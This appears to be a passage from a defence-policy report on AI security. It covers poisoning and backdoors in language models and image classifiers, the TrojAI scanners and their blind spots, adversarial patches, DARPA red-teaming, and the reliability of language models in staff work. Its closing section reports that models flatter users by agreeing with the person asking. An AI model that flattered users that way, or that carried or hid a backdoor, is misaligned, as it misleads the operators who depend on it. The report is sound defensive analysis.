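Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a language model instructed to answer only in German write 5,000 lists of numbers, all requested by a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested by other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

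Their explanation is that in the poisoned data the task and the trigger always occur together, so training has no way to tell which one goes with the German. It tends to link the behaviour to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple formula captures this:

Strength of backdoor = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

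Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, but 100,000 unrelated ones leave it at 3%. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants themselves.

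They also tested a small image classifier. They put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7, then checked whether the patch also made the classifier read other digits as 7s. It did so 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the type of clean data caused the rise, not the amount. An inspector could still have caught this backdoor by testing patched digits from 0 to 4, because the patch worked on those almost every time, with or without clean data.

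A common safety check is to train a test model on each new batch of data and see whether it misbehaves. Clarke and colleagues show that a batch can pass this check and still create a backdoor once developers mix it with other data. Suppose one ally's photographs all have a date stamp in the corner and another's do not. If someone has poisoned the stamped set, adding the unstamped photographs could provide the contrast that turns the stamp into a trigger. Developers should test the final mixture, and could remove features that identify a source before merging, although nobody has yet shown that this works. The experiments used two small language models and one tiny classifier, all with poison the researchers designed. Earlier studies found that clean data weakened a backdoor or made no difference.

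### Scanning finished models: the TrojAI programme

A buyer who cannot inspect a model's training data can still check the model itself for backdoors. TrojAI began work in 2020 to find out how well software could detect them. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. In each round of testing, research teams received models labelled as clean or backdoored and used them to build a scanner. They submitted the scanner as sealed software, which NIST ran offline on models the teams had never seen. The scanner estimated the probability that each model contained a backdoor. In many rounds, NIST held back a further set of models to check whether teams were tuning their scanners to the test.

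The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works poorly on large models, where a backdoor changes too little to stand out. Trigger inversion uses the model's behaviour instead, searching for a small change to the input that reliably forces one particular answer. If that change is suspiciously small, the model probably has a backdoor. This method takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues say it is arguably the more successful of the two.

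The table gives the best trigger-inversion scores in some of the rounds.

| Task of the scanned models | Round | Best score | Hidden test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 | 100 |
| Image classification | February 2021 | 0.93 | 288 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 | 216 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 | 144 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.93 | 185 |
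| Spotting hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | 48 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | 12 |

Each score is the chance that the scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, not a detection rate. Guessing would score 0.5. A buyer still has to choose a threshold for rejecting models, and when backdoors are rare, most of the rejected models can be sound, just as most of an image detector's alerts can be false when launchers are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test where half the models have backdoors, nine flags in ten are correct. If only one supplied model in 50 has a backdoor, about one flag in six is correct.

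Scanners often did much worse on models from other rounds, even when the task was the same. The organisers ran the scanners from three image-classification rounds on one another's models. One team's scanners for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team improved with practice. Its December scanners also worked on the August models but failed on the February ones, while some of its February scanners did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. Every team had to do substantial new work to move from images to text. Scanners were also very sensitive to details of how the developer had trained the model, which a buyer may not know.

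The perfect score for language models is weak evidence because it rests on only 12 hidden models, and each backdoor in them worked at least 95% of the time. The organisers later ran the four scanners with perfect scores on 12 other models whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst result was little better than guessing. An attacker may still find such a backdoor useful. If a trigger hides a launcher only 30% of the time, an enemy with ten launchers can expect to hide three. Weaker backdoors made less difference in an earlier round with question-answering models, where they reduced the typical score by less than 0.05.

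Scanners also flagged clean models. Some models had learned false shortcuts from untampered data, such as associating grass with cows, and an opponent can exploit these like planted triggers. The organisers call such shortcuts "natural Trojans". Flagging them is a false alarm for a buyer checking whether a supplier is trustworthy, but useful to a buyer checking whether the model is safe to use.

Removing a backdoor proved harder than detecting one. The organisers measured success with a score called fidelity:

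Fidelity = share of the backdoor's success removed × share of normal accuracy kept

A repair that cuts a trigger's success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One team reached 0.94 on image classifiers, using 300 reference pictures. The best entry on a results table for language models from late 2024 scored about 0.52. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. They are more pessimistic about large language models, where almost any phrase or topic could be a trigger and, in their view, the number of possible inputs makes older scanning methods obsolete.

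For a research sponsor, these results justify using scanners as one of several checks on image models and funding research into how well the scanners work on unfamiliar image models. The results are too weak to support accepting a language model just because a scanner found nothing.

### What an enemy gains from a copy

A small detection model may take up only 40 megabytes. An insider could copy it to a memory card in seconds, and an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may find the model on board.

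An attacker who doesn't have a model's file can still copy the model by querying it. They send it pictures, record the answers, and train their own model on the pairs. At ten pictures a second, collecting 100,000 answers takes less than three hours. The copy is approximate, but it improves faster if each answer includes a confidence score, because "launcher, 0.62" contains more information than "launcher". A classified detector is hard for an attacker to query, but its supplier may sell a similar product to civilian customers, which the attacker could query instead.

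A copy of a detection model lets an enemy test many disguises without losing vehicles. Suppose one netting pattern in 500 hides a launcher from the detector. An enemy who can try only five patterns in the field, losing a vehicle each time one fails, has about a 1% chance of finding one that works. With a copy of the detector, the enemy can test 1,000 patterns on a computer in an afternoon, which raises the chance to 86%. An enemy who has the model file itself can search faster than by random trial, using software to calculate which change to the pattern lowers the launcher's score most. Disguises that fool an approximate copy often fool the original too if the two models learned from similar data.

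A force can limit how many queries each account may make and log unusual volumes. It can hide confidence scores from users, but other systems need those scores to merge reports from several sensors. It can also encrypt the model on a drone and keep the key only in temporary memory, so it disappears when the power fails. But a drone that restarts in flight then needs a new key over a link the enemy may be jamming.

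None of these measures will protect a detector for long if the force loses drones every week. For detectors on expendable drones, it is safer to assume that the enemy has a copy and to spend the money on quickly replacing the model with one trained on different data. Expensive protection against theft makes more sense for a large model that never leaves a guarded data centre.

Armed forces also copy models through their outputs when they train a small model, meant to run on a cheap device, on a larger model's answers. Clarke and colleagues warn that this can pass unwanted behaviour to the smaller model, even when the answers look harmless. Whoever trains the smaller model should therefore record which model supplied the answers.

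### What the defences cost

In May 2025 the NSA published guidance on AI data security with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers three risks: untrustworthy data suppliers, deliberate poisoning, and data that gradually stops matching the real world. Its advice includes tracking where data came from, checking that files have not changed, signing approved versions with quantum-resistant signatures, and reassessing risks regularly.

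Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys an expired address can replace the picture after the collection's makers have inspected it. Users can detect the swap if the makers recorded a hash of the picture when they inspected it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The check also rejects pictures that a website has harmlessly resized, so users lose some good data.

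Signing a file takes very little computation. The harder work is guarding the signing keys, replacing them after a theft, and making every device refuse unsigned models, even in an emergency when the only available update is unsigned. Checking a signature also can't reveal a wrong label in the training data or a backdoor that was already in the maker's own model.

Provenance records list who collected, labelled and changed each item of training data, and which models used it. They rarely reveal an attack alone, but they make recovery possible. If a labelling firm discovers a spy on its staff two years later, investigators can find every photograph that person handled and every model trained on them. Without records, investigators have to suspect all of the firm's work. Keeping records takes staff time for as long as the data is in use, and nobody can reconstruct them for most old data. Records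 for intelligence material may also be secret.

Curating data means having people check it. If labelling a photograph takes 30 seconds, 100,000 photographs take 833 hours, and having a second person label them all independently doubles that. This is feasible for a detector but infeasible for the text used to train a large language model. Scanning a model for backdoors takes computing time and produces false alarms. It works better when the force has kept a clean copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues found that comparing the two versions made a backdoor much easier to find.

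Retraining is the most thorough remedy, provided it starts from a copy of the model that predates the tampering and leaves out the suspect data. Adding clean data to a compromised model's training is unreliable. It may weaken the backdoor, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the German experiment shows that similar clean data can also help a model learn a backdoor when poisoned examples remain. Retraining a small detector may take only days, but few armed forces could afford to repeat the pretraining of a frontier model, so they depend on its developer.

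Most programmes should start with provenance records and a trusted earlier copy of the model, because scanning and retraining both work better with them. Keeping these mostly takes disciplined routine work, so a sponsor can fund it from the operating budget and save research money for scanners that work on unfamiliar models.

### Sections 1512 and 1513

The US defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, made some of this work a legal duty. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the defence secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must cover tampering, supply-chain attacks, copying a model through its outputs ("model extraction"), and model files that run malicious code when opened. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and requirements for staff training.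 The secretary also had to review current practice and report the gaps to the armed services committees by 31 August.

The next section of the act, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and contract rules must enforce it. The framework covers training data, source code, evaluation software and model weights. Its strictest level, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must also weigh the framework's benefits against how much it would slow AI development. According to *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the section requires a status update to Congress by 16 June but sets no deadline for the framework itself.

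Public reporting does not show whether the department has delivered the policy, the report or the status update. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner commentary published about three weeks before the August deadline, described the report as still due. Under the act, the department must send the report to the committees but does not have to publish it, so it may have been delivered without becoming public. If the department kept the policy internal, suppliers would still not know what it will require of them.

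Congress told the department to build the framework, as far as feasible, on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for defence contractors, but the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026 (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). That phase would have required many contractors to get an independent security assessment from 10 November (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). Officials feared that the requirement would drive companies out of defence work, and described the pause as cutting red tape rather than security (SC Media, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026).

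The existing security requirements still apply. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department is relying on contractors' self-assessments and its own inspections during the pause. More than half of the 1,100-plus responses to its consultation supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

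The suspension leaves both sections of the act in place, but for now it removes the independent assessors on whom an AI framework could have relied, so more suppliers will judge their own security. This matters more for theft than for poisoning, because the standard behind the certification is designed to keep sensitive information confidential. A company could meet every requirement in it and still deliver a detector with a backdoor from a public dataset, so the AI framework would have to add checks on data sources and finished models with or without the assessors. Crowell & Moring note that the certification scheme itself began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took years to finalise.

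A House Armed Services Committee draft of the next defence act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. If the draft becomes law, the programme could begin to supply evidence that sponsors lack about how often anyone tampers with military models.

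## Making image recognition resist deliberate deception

An opponent without access to the training data or the model file can still attack an image detector by changing what its camera sees. An adversarial attack is any input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Military researchers have worried most about the adversarial patch, a printed pattern on or near an object that makes the detector miss or mislabel it. Researchers have repeatedly made patches work on stored images but have had much less success with printed patches filmed from the air. Funding for the problem should depend largely on that difference.

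### Goals, knowledge and access

A demand for "robustness to attack" means little until the sponsor describes the attacker. The attacker may want to hide a launcher, disguise it as a lorry, or make the system report many launchers that don't exist. Each goal needs its own test. A hidden launcher produces no alert for anyone to check, while a false detection prompts someone to look at the image.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a "white-box" attack, they have a copy of it and can calculate the effect of any change to an image. In a "black-box" attack, they see only the model's answers or have to use a pattern designed against another model. Most published results come from white-box attacks. White-box access is a reasonable assumption for detectors on drones that crash behind enemy lines, but it overstates the danger from an attacker who has no copy.

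The access an attack requires matters just as much. An attacker could alter the digital picture after the camera takes it, interfere with the camera, or change the scene. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that an intruder already inside a network can probably do far worse than adjust pixels. Changing the scene requires no break-in, because an army can put whatever it likes on the roofs of its own vehicles to hide them. Military research therefore most needs to settle this last case.

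### Why a designed pattern works

A detector turns thousands of pixel values into a score, and each pixel moves the score slightly up or down. A simplified detector might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, then add the results. A person would hardly notice if every pixel's brightness changed by 0.01. If the changes are random, they typically move the score by only about 0.01, because most of their effects cancel out. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that they all lower the score, it falls by 1, a hundred times as far.

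Real detectors are more complicated, but they behave enough like this over small changes for the attack to work. An attacker can also print a patch, which uses the same idea but changes one small area a lot instead of the whole picture slightly.

| Cause of error | What changes | Does the enemy need to know the model? | Would it fool a person looking at the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | A small area, in a pattern designed against a model | Usually | No, the vehicle stays in plain view |
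| Camouflage net | Outline, colour and texture | No | Often |
| Decoy | A false object appears | No | Often, until a closer look |
| Fog, dust or snow | The whole picture, with no purpose behind it | No | Sometimes |

Weather also differs from the other three because nobody chooses it. A detector that is right 95% of the time in fog will probably stay near 95% in similar fog. That average is a poor guide to how the detector will perform against an opponent who searches for the cases it gets wrong and reproduces them on every vehicle.

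### Why tests need a plain patch

Covering part of an object makes it harder to recognise, whatever the cover looks like. To find out how much a patch's design adds to this effect, researchers need a control patch, plain or random, of the same size and in the same place.

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) shows the value of a control. The team, which included staff of the Dutch defence ministry, digitally added patches to overhead pictures of aeroplanes. It measured the detector's average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are right, as a percentage of its score on the unaltered pictures. A patch covering about 4% of the box around each plane cut this figure to 5.6%. Random noise of the same size cut it to 52.3%, so about half the drop came from simply covering part of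 the plane.

A patch a quarter of that size did less damage, cutting average precision to 37.8%, but it is better evidence that the design matters, because noise of the same size only cut it to 94.0%. Placing a patch beside the plane had little effect.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared three placements of patches on cars. They measured how much each patch lowered the detector's "objectness" score, its confidence that any object is there. They also measured average precision, which was 56.2% with no patch.

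| Placement (digital test) | Cut in score, designed | Cut in score, random | Average precision left, designed | Average precision left, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch on the roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Three strips around the car | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Two strips, one on each side | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9% | 39.7% |

The three strips reduced the score the most, by 85.51%. Woo and Lee conclude that the designed patterns caused most of the drop in detection, rather than the covering itself. The scores support that conclusion, but average precision supports it only for the two side strips. A random patch on the roof caused 72% as much loss in average precision as the designed patch, and random strips around the car caused 59% as much as the designed strips. Whether a patch "defeats" a detector can therefore depend on which measure the researchers report.

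### What happened with printed patches

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) report the most successful outdoor test in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for car roofs and strips 3.2 metres long to lay around the cars. They filmed three cars, some from a tenth floor 40 metres up and others from a drone at 60 metres.

On the street below the building, the roof patches cut the detector's score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. In the car park under the drone, the score fell to between 21% and 75% of normal, depending on the car. The strips had worked better than the roof patch in digital tests on the street scene, but they worked worse outdoors, cutting the score to 43% of normal for one car and 75% for another.

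Woo and Lee also report that a roof patch works best outdoors. However, their outdoor figures match those of Du and colleagues to the third decimal place, and they cite the earlier paper in their table, so the two papers count as one field test. They plausibly explain the reversal by noting that a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, whereas strips on the ground work only while they line up with the car. They give no outdoor result for the two side strips.

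Du and colleagues did not test a plain sheet outdoors, which is a serious gap. In their digital tests, a random roof patch cut the score by 29% on the street and by 51% in the car park, so an unknown part of the outdoor effect may have come simply from covering the roof. They also designed the patches using pictures of the same two places, an advantage that few enemies would have. A lower score also does not always mean that the detector misses the car. A car that normally scores 0.95 would still score 0.71 if the patch cut its score by 25%, well above a typical detection threshold of 0.5.

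Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, got the opposite result. They fixed patches 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep, laid others along its route through the Californian desert, and filmed it from a drone, mostly from about 120 metres. They found no frame in the 22 videos in which a patch worked as intended.

The larger digital patch cut one detector's recall (the share of vehicles found) from 0.62 to 0.01, while a random patch cut it only to 0.38. Another detector's recall hardly changed, but its average precision fell from 0.71 to 0.02 because the patch filled the picture with false detections. The digital patches also worked when the team pasted them into the desert footage, so the problem lay in the move to print.

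Scale is the most likely explanation. One patch, designed on satellite pictures, would have covered 48 metres of ground on each side, about 40 times the width of the printed sheet. In one digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely. The team had designed only one patch to tolerate changes in size. The detectors were also weak, and the team judged some results by eye.

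The two field tests conflict less than they seem to. Du and colleagues designed each patch for its printed size and intended location, and their patches worked to some extent. The desert test is good evidence that a patch taken straight from a digital experiment will fail, but weaker evidence about what a well-funded army could achieve. Hartnett and colleagues, however, suspect that even a much larger effort would struggle to produce a patch that works across many real conditions.

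The newest attempt is by Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They limited their main patch to colours their printer could reproduce and to a size that fits on a flat part of a vehicle, then compared every result with a control of the same size. In simulation, no patch beat its control by more than 2.6 percentage points on any of the four detectors. On one detector, the designed patch succeeded in 5.3% of cases and the control in 4.9%. Some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, were much easier to fool.

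Next, they printed the patch, put it on two die-cast model cars and photographed them at distances that imitate a flying camera. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is below 13.3% with 95% confidence. This does not rule out the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted, because at that rate all 21 attempts would fail about 7% of the time.

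The real limit is probably higher, because the 21 pairs of photographs came from only seven camera positions. Counting them as seven attempts raises the limit to about 35%. The session's only success came at the closest distance, which was outside the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing their limit as a result about full-size vehicles outdoors.

### Which military sensors are most exposed

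How much ground each pixel covers matters more than height, because a zoom lens can make up for distance. A patch two metres wide spans about 36 pixels if each covers 5.6 centimetres, as in Shrestha and colleagues' work. In a satellite picture with 30-centimetre pixels, it spans about seven, too few to show a detailed pattern. Vehicles in satellite pictures are therefore the least promising use for a patch. Aircraft and ships have room for bigger patterns and are harder to cover with nets, so Adhikari and colleagues consider patches a realistic alternative for them.

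A drone's camera captures a patch in much more detail from low altitude. In simulation, against one segmentation model, the patch made by Shrestha and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time from heights of 19 to 30 metres and 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Its success rate also fell with the angle of view, from 29% with the camera almost directly overhead to zero when the camera pointed more than 60 degrees away from vertical. A patch on a vehicle's roof might therefore work against a drone that dives steeply, but the roof would barely be visible to a drone approaching low from the side.

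Striking pictures in research papers can also mislead buyers. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each image, the patterns removed 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch itself. An army painting its fleet in advance needs one pattern for every vehicle and view, and a pattern of that kind removed 6.5%.

None of the five patch studies tested a military detector, an infrared camera or radar. Du and colleagues used detector designs from 2018 or earlier, as did the RAND-led team. Newer models were trained on far more images, which may make them harder to fool, but this needs to be tested.

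### What the defences achieve

Many defences look good until somebody who knows how they work attacks them. A fair test lets the attacker adapt, as a real opponent would after recovering a few drones. It also counts mistakes on ordinary pictures, since these greatly outnumber attacked ones.

Adversarial training is the most established defence. During training, developers alter pictures to fool the model and teach it to label them correctly. In a 2018 experiment, Madry and colleagues used small photographs of ten kinds of object and let the attacker change each colour value by up to about 3%. An ordinary model was right 95.2% of the time on clean pictures and 3.5% under attack. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%.

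The defence lowered ordinary accuracy by about eight points and still failed in more than half of the attacks. It also needs several times as much computing. The gain has held up fairly well against stronger attacks of the same kind, but it doesn't automatically carry over to patches, which change a small area by much more than 3%. Developers also have to include patches in the training, in realistic places and sizes.

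Input filters are meant to clean a picture before it reaches the detector, for example by compressing it or smoothing areas with suspiciously sharp texture. Guo and colleagues reported in 2018 that their best filter stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the model but not the filter. The same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that accounted for the filters and reduced accuracy to zero. A filter can also erase real detail, which is a problem when a distant vehicle is only 20 pixels long.

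Shrestha and colleagues suggest that patch filters may have more trouble finding a printable pattern, which has a coarser texture, than the sharp digital patterns on which researchers usually test them, but they did not test any filters. They also warn that without a plain control, researchers may credit a filter with removing an effect that the design never caused.

A second type of sensor helps if the enemy can't fool both at once. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle from the camera 60% of the time, and an infrared detector independently misses 10% of vehicles. If either sensor can raise an alert, the system misses only 6% of vehicles, but its false alarm rate rises to roughly the sum of the two detectors' rates. Requiring both sensors to agree sharply reduces false alarms, but the enemy needs to fool only one sensor to prevent an alert.

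These figures are invented, and their weak point is the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. In 2021 Cao, Wang and colleagues designed solid objects that self-driving software failed to detect even though it combined a camera with lidar (a laser that measures distance), and they reported success rates above 90%. On the battlefield, a net that blocks both heat and visible light could have a similar effect, even if the enemy knew nothing about the model. Testers therefore need to measure the benefit of a second sensor in trials with materials the enemy is likely to use, rather than estimate it by multiplying two error rates.

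Certified defences give a mathematical guarantee against attacks within a stated limit. One, PatchCleanser, covers different parts of a picture in turn and compares the model's answers, since at least one cover will hide any patch within the size limit. Its makers, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, reported in 2022 that it classified 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, about one percentage point fewer than without the defence. For 62.1%, they could prove that no square patch covering 2% of the picture would change the correct answer, even if an attacker designed the patch to beat the defence.

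However, the roof sheets that Du and colleagues used would exceed the guarantee's limit in a picture cropped closely around the car, because they covered one square metre, or about 12% of a car seen from above. PatchCleanser also has to run the model many times for each picture, which is difficult on a small drone. And it names the main object in a picture, which is easier than finding every vehicle in a landscape.

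People can catch some of what software misses, because a colourful patch on a roof is obvious to anyone who looks. But Adhikari and colleagues describe a system in which analysts see only the pictures that the detector has flagged, so they can reject a false launcher but will never see a hidden one. Sending analysts a random sample of unflagged pictures helps only a little, because if they check 2% of them, they have a 2% chance of seeing the one that shows the hidden launcher.

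Separate software that flags pictures with odd patterns for a person to check would be better, and the Dutch team was working on such a system. An attacker can use duller colours to avoid detection, but in the team's tests this made the patch much less effective. That trade-off favours the defender, although the team did not publish how many patches a person would catch or how many harmless awnings and tarpaulins that person would have to check.

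### From GARD to SABER

In 2019 DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), its first large programme on this problem. At the time, researchers tended to publish a defence against one attack, and other researchers soon broke it. GARD aimed to develop defences that would work against many kinds of attack, and theory to explain why models are vulnerable.

Its most durable products are testing tools. In 2021 its researchers released a platform for repeating tests, a library of attacks and defences, training material, and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. Hartnett and colleagues built their patches with that library, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. These tools make it easy to check a supplier's claims, but they mostly test a model on stored pictures.

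The successor programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), starts from that weakness. According to DARPA's programme description, *SABER*, attacks of this kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to systems in the field remains largely unknown. The programme aims to build a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, that can test ground vehicles and drones under realistic conditions.

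The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work concentrated too much on the model. The sensors, data links and surroundings are also open to attack. His slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), mark eight points of attack, from the scene in front of the camera to the training database. The red team may combine physical objects, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as they cause a fault in the AI. For example, it might jam a drone's control link so that the drone has to fly itself, then feed its camera something misleading.

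The 24-month plan starts with four months of preparation, followed by two nine-month exercises and two months to write up the lessons. Each exercise includes experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions.

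Bastian scores the red team like this:

Effectiveness = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. The programme's target is a 20% rise in the score between the first and third experiments, and ideally 40% by the fourth.

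Suppose an attack slows a vehicle to 60% of its normal speed, T and C are both 0.5, and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The score is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.82. If the team then halves its time and cost, the score rises to 2.35, an increase of 29%, although the vehicle goes no slower. A faster, cheaper attack does help an enemy, but a sponsor who wants to know how vulnerable the vehicle is should ask for P on its own.

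DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes several features that make the exercises more realistic than the published studies. The red team will work with different amounts of information about its target, from full access to almost none. It has to consider effects on several sensors at once and will experiment with how noticeable its attacks are. The programme does not cover language models or defence. The red team will report its findings to each system's developers, but repairs will need funding from outside SABER.

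The work has started later than the first plans implied. DARPA asked for full proposals by May 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million in May. No results from the exercises are public, and the full results may never be, because participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve every publication. A sponsor in an allied government would be wise to ask for access to the findings before paying for a similar programme.

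### Jamming, decoys and bad weather

In an AUKUS trial in South Australia in late 2023, British and American robotic ground vehicles carried out missions while Australian scientists tried to disrupt them. According to Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, the attackers used electronic warfare, lasers and interference with navigation signals such as GPS, but not patches. The vehicles were unarmed, and their tasks included scouting routes and simulating missile launchers.

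The Australian Department of Defence (2024) called the trial, known as TORVICE, a success because it brought the three countries' technology together to test how the vehicles coped. Neither government published how many missions the vehicles completed with and without interference. The trial is evidence that allies can stage such tests together, but buyers can't use it to judge how robust the vehicles were.

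Evidence from Ukraine also points towards simpler methods. In August 2022 the Washington Post quoted Ukrainian officials as saying that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Jamming has been even more damaging. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and about 6% of the time weeks later, once Russian forces had adapted.

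Russia has also laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on it. Moore gave no figures, and the Ukrainian officials had reason to exaggerate how well their decoys worked. Still, the tyres are close to the plain control that most patch studies lack. If they work, an attacker can deceive a model without having a copy of it or designing a pattern.

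The main argument against giving priority to adversarial patches is that the enemy has easier ways to deceive image recognition. Hartnett and colleagues sensibly propose that an attack deserves concern only if the enemy has no easier or more effective alternative. Netting, mud and plywood are cheap and fool both people and software. Distribution shift, caused by snow or smoke for example, can also lead to errors without any enemy action.

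The case for making this research a priority is that an enemy could develop a printed patch that works, put it on every vehicle in a fleet for the cost of printing, and fool every drone that runs the same detector. The enemy could also keep the method secret until a war begins.

As a rough illustration, suppose that bad weather and ordinary netting hide 20 out of 100 launchers from a detector, and that a working patch hides a launcher 60% of the time. If five launchers carry such patches, three of them are hidden. A project that halves the number hidden by weather and netting reveals ten launchers, while a perfect defence against patches reveals three. The patch defence reveals more only once about 17 launchers carry a working patch. An army could paint that many in a few weeks, but a research programme might need years to respond.

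Nobody yet knows whether a patch can hide a full-size military vehicle from a current detector, so researchers should test this before starting any large programme of defences. A useful trial would film real vehicles with the cameras and infrared sensors that a force uses, at its usual ranges and angles. It would compare designed patches with plain sheets of the same size, and both with nets and decoys. If the designed patches did no better than the plain sheets, the force could treat them as one more kind of camouflage.

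More varied training pictures and a second type of sensor are useful whatever the trial shows, because they help against tyres and snow as well as printed patterns. Adversarial training and certified defences reduce accuracy or take more computing time, and they do less against those everyday problems, so they are better kept as small research projects until a field trial justifies expanding them.

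## Making language models and agents dependable in staff work

Headquarters staff give language models jobs with no fixed list of answers, such as summarizing the night's reports, searching thousands of intelligence documents, drafting several alternative plans ("courses of action" in military terms) or ranking targets. US forces already used Claude to rank targets during the US campaign against Iran. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that, during the same campaign, technical specialists prototyped dozens of apps beside the staff of US Transportation Command. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, outline agents for Brazil's armed forces that would also suggest supply routes, compare an enemy's equipment with Brazil's own and flag new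 radar contacts.

### Errors inside a good paragraph

A language model's mistakes are harder to notice and count than a detector's, because they usually appear among correct sentences. The best-known mistake is inventing a fact that the documents don't contain. For example, a summary of an engineering report may give a bridge's load limit even if the report omits it. HalluLens, the benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, is dated. It is also a poor guide to staff work, because it tested what models could recall from training, while a staff assistant normally answers from documents it has searched. A force can test its assistant by asking questions about the force's own documents, including some that the documents can't answer, and counting the invented facts.

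Wording and chance also affect the answer. An officer who asks whether a brigade can cross a river on Thursday may get a more hopeful reply than one who asks what could stop it. The software normally picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so asking the same question twice can produce different advice.

Models also tend to agree with the person asking. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters sometimes preferred an agreeable answer to a correct one. If a commander's question assumes an attack from the north, the reply may list only the evidence for such an attack. Staff can test for this by asking again with the opposite assumption.

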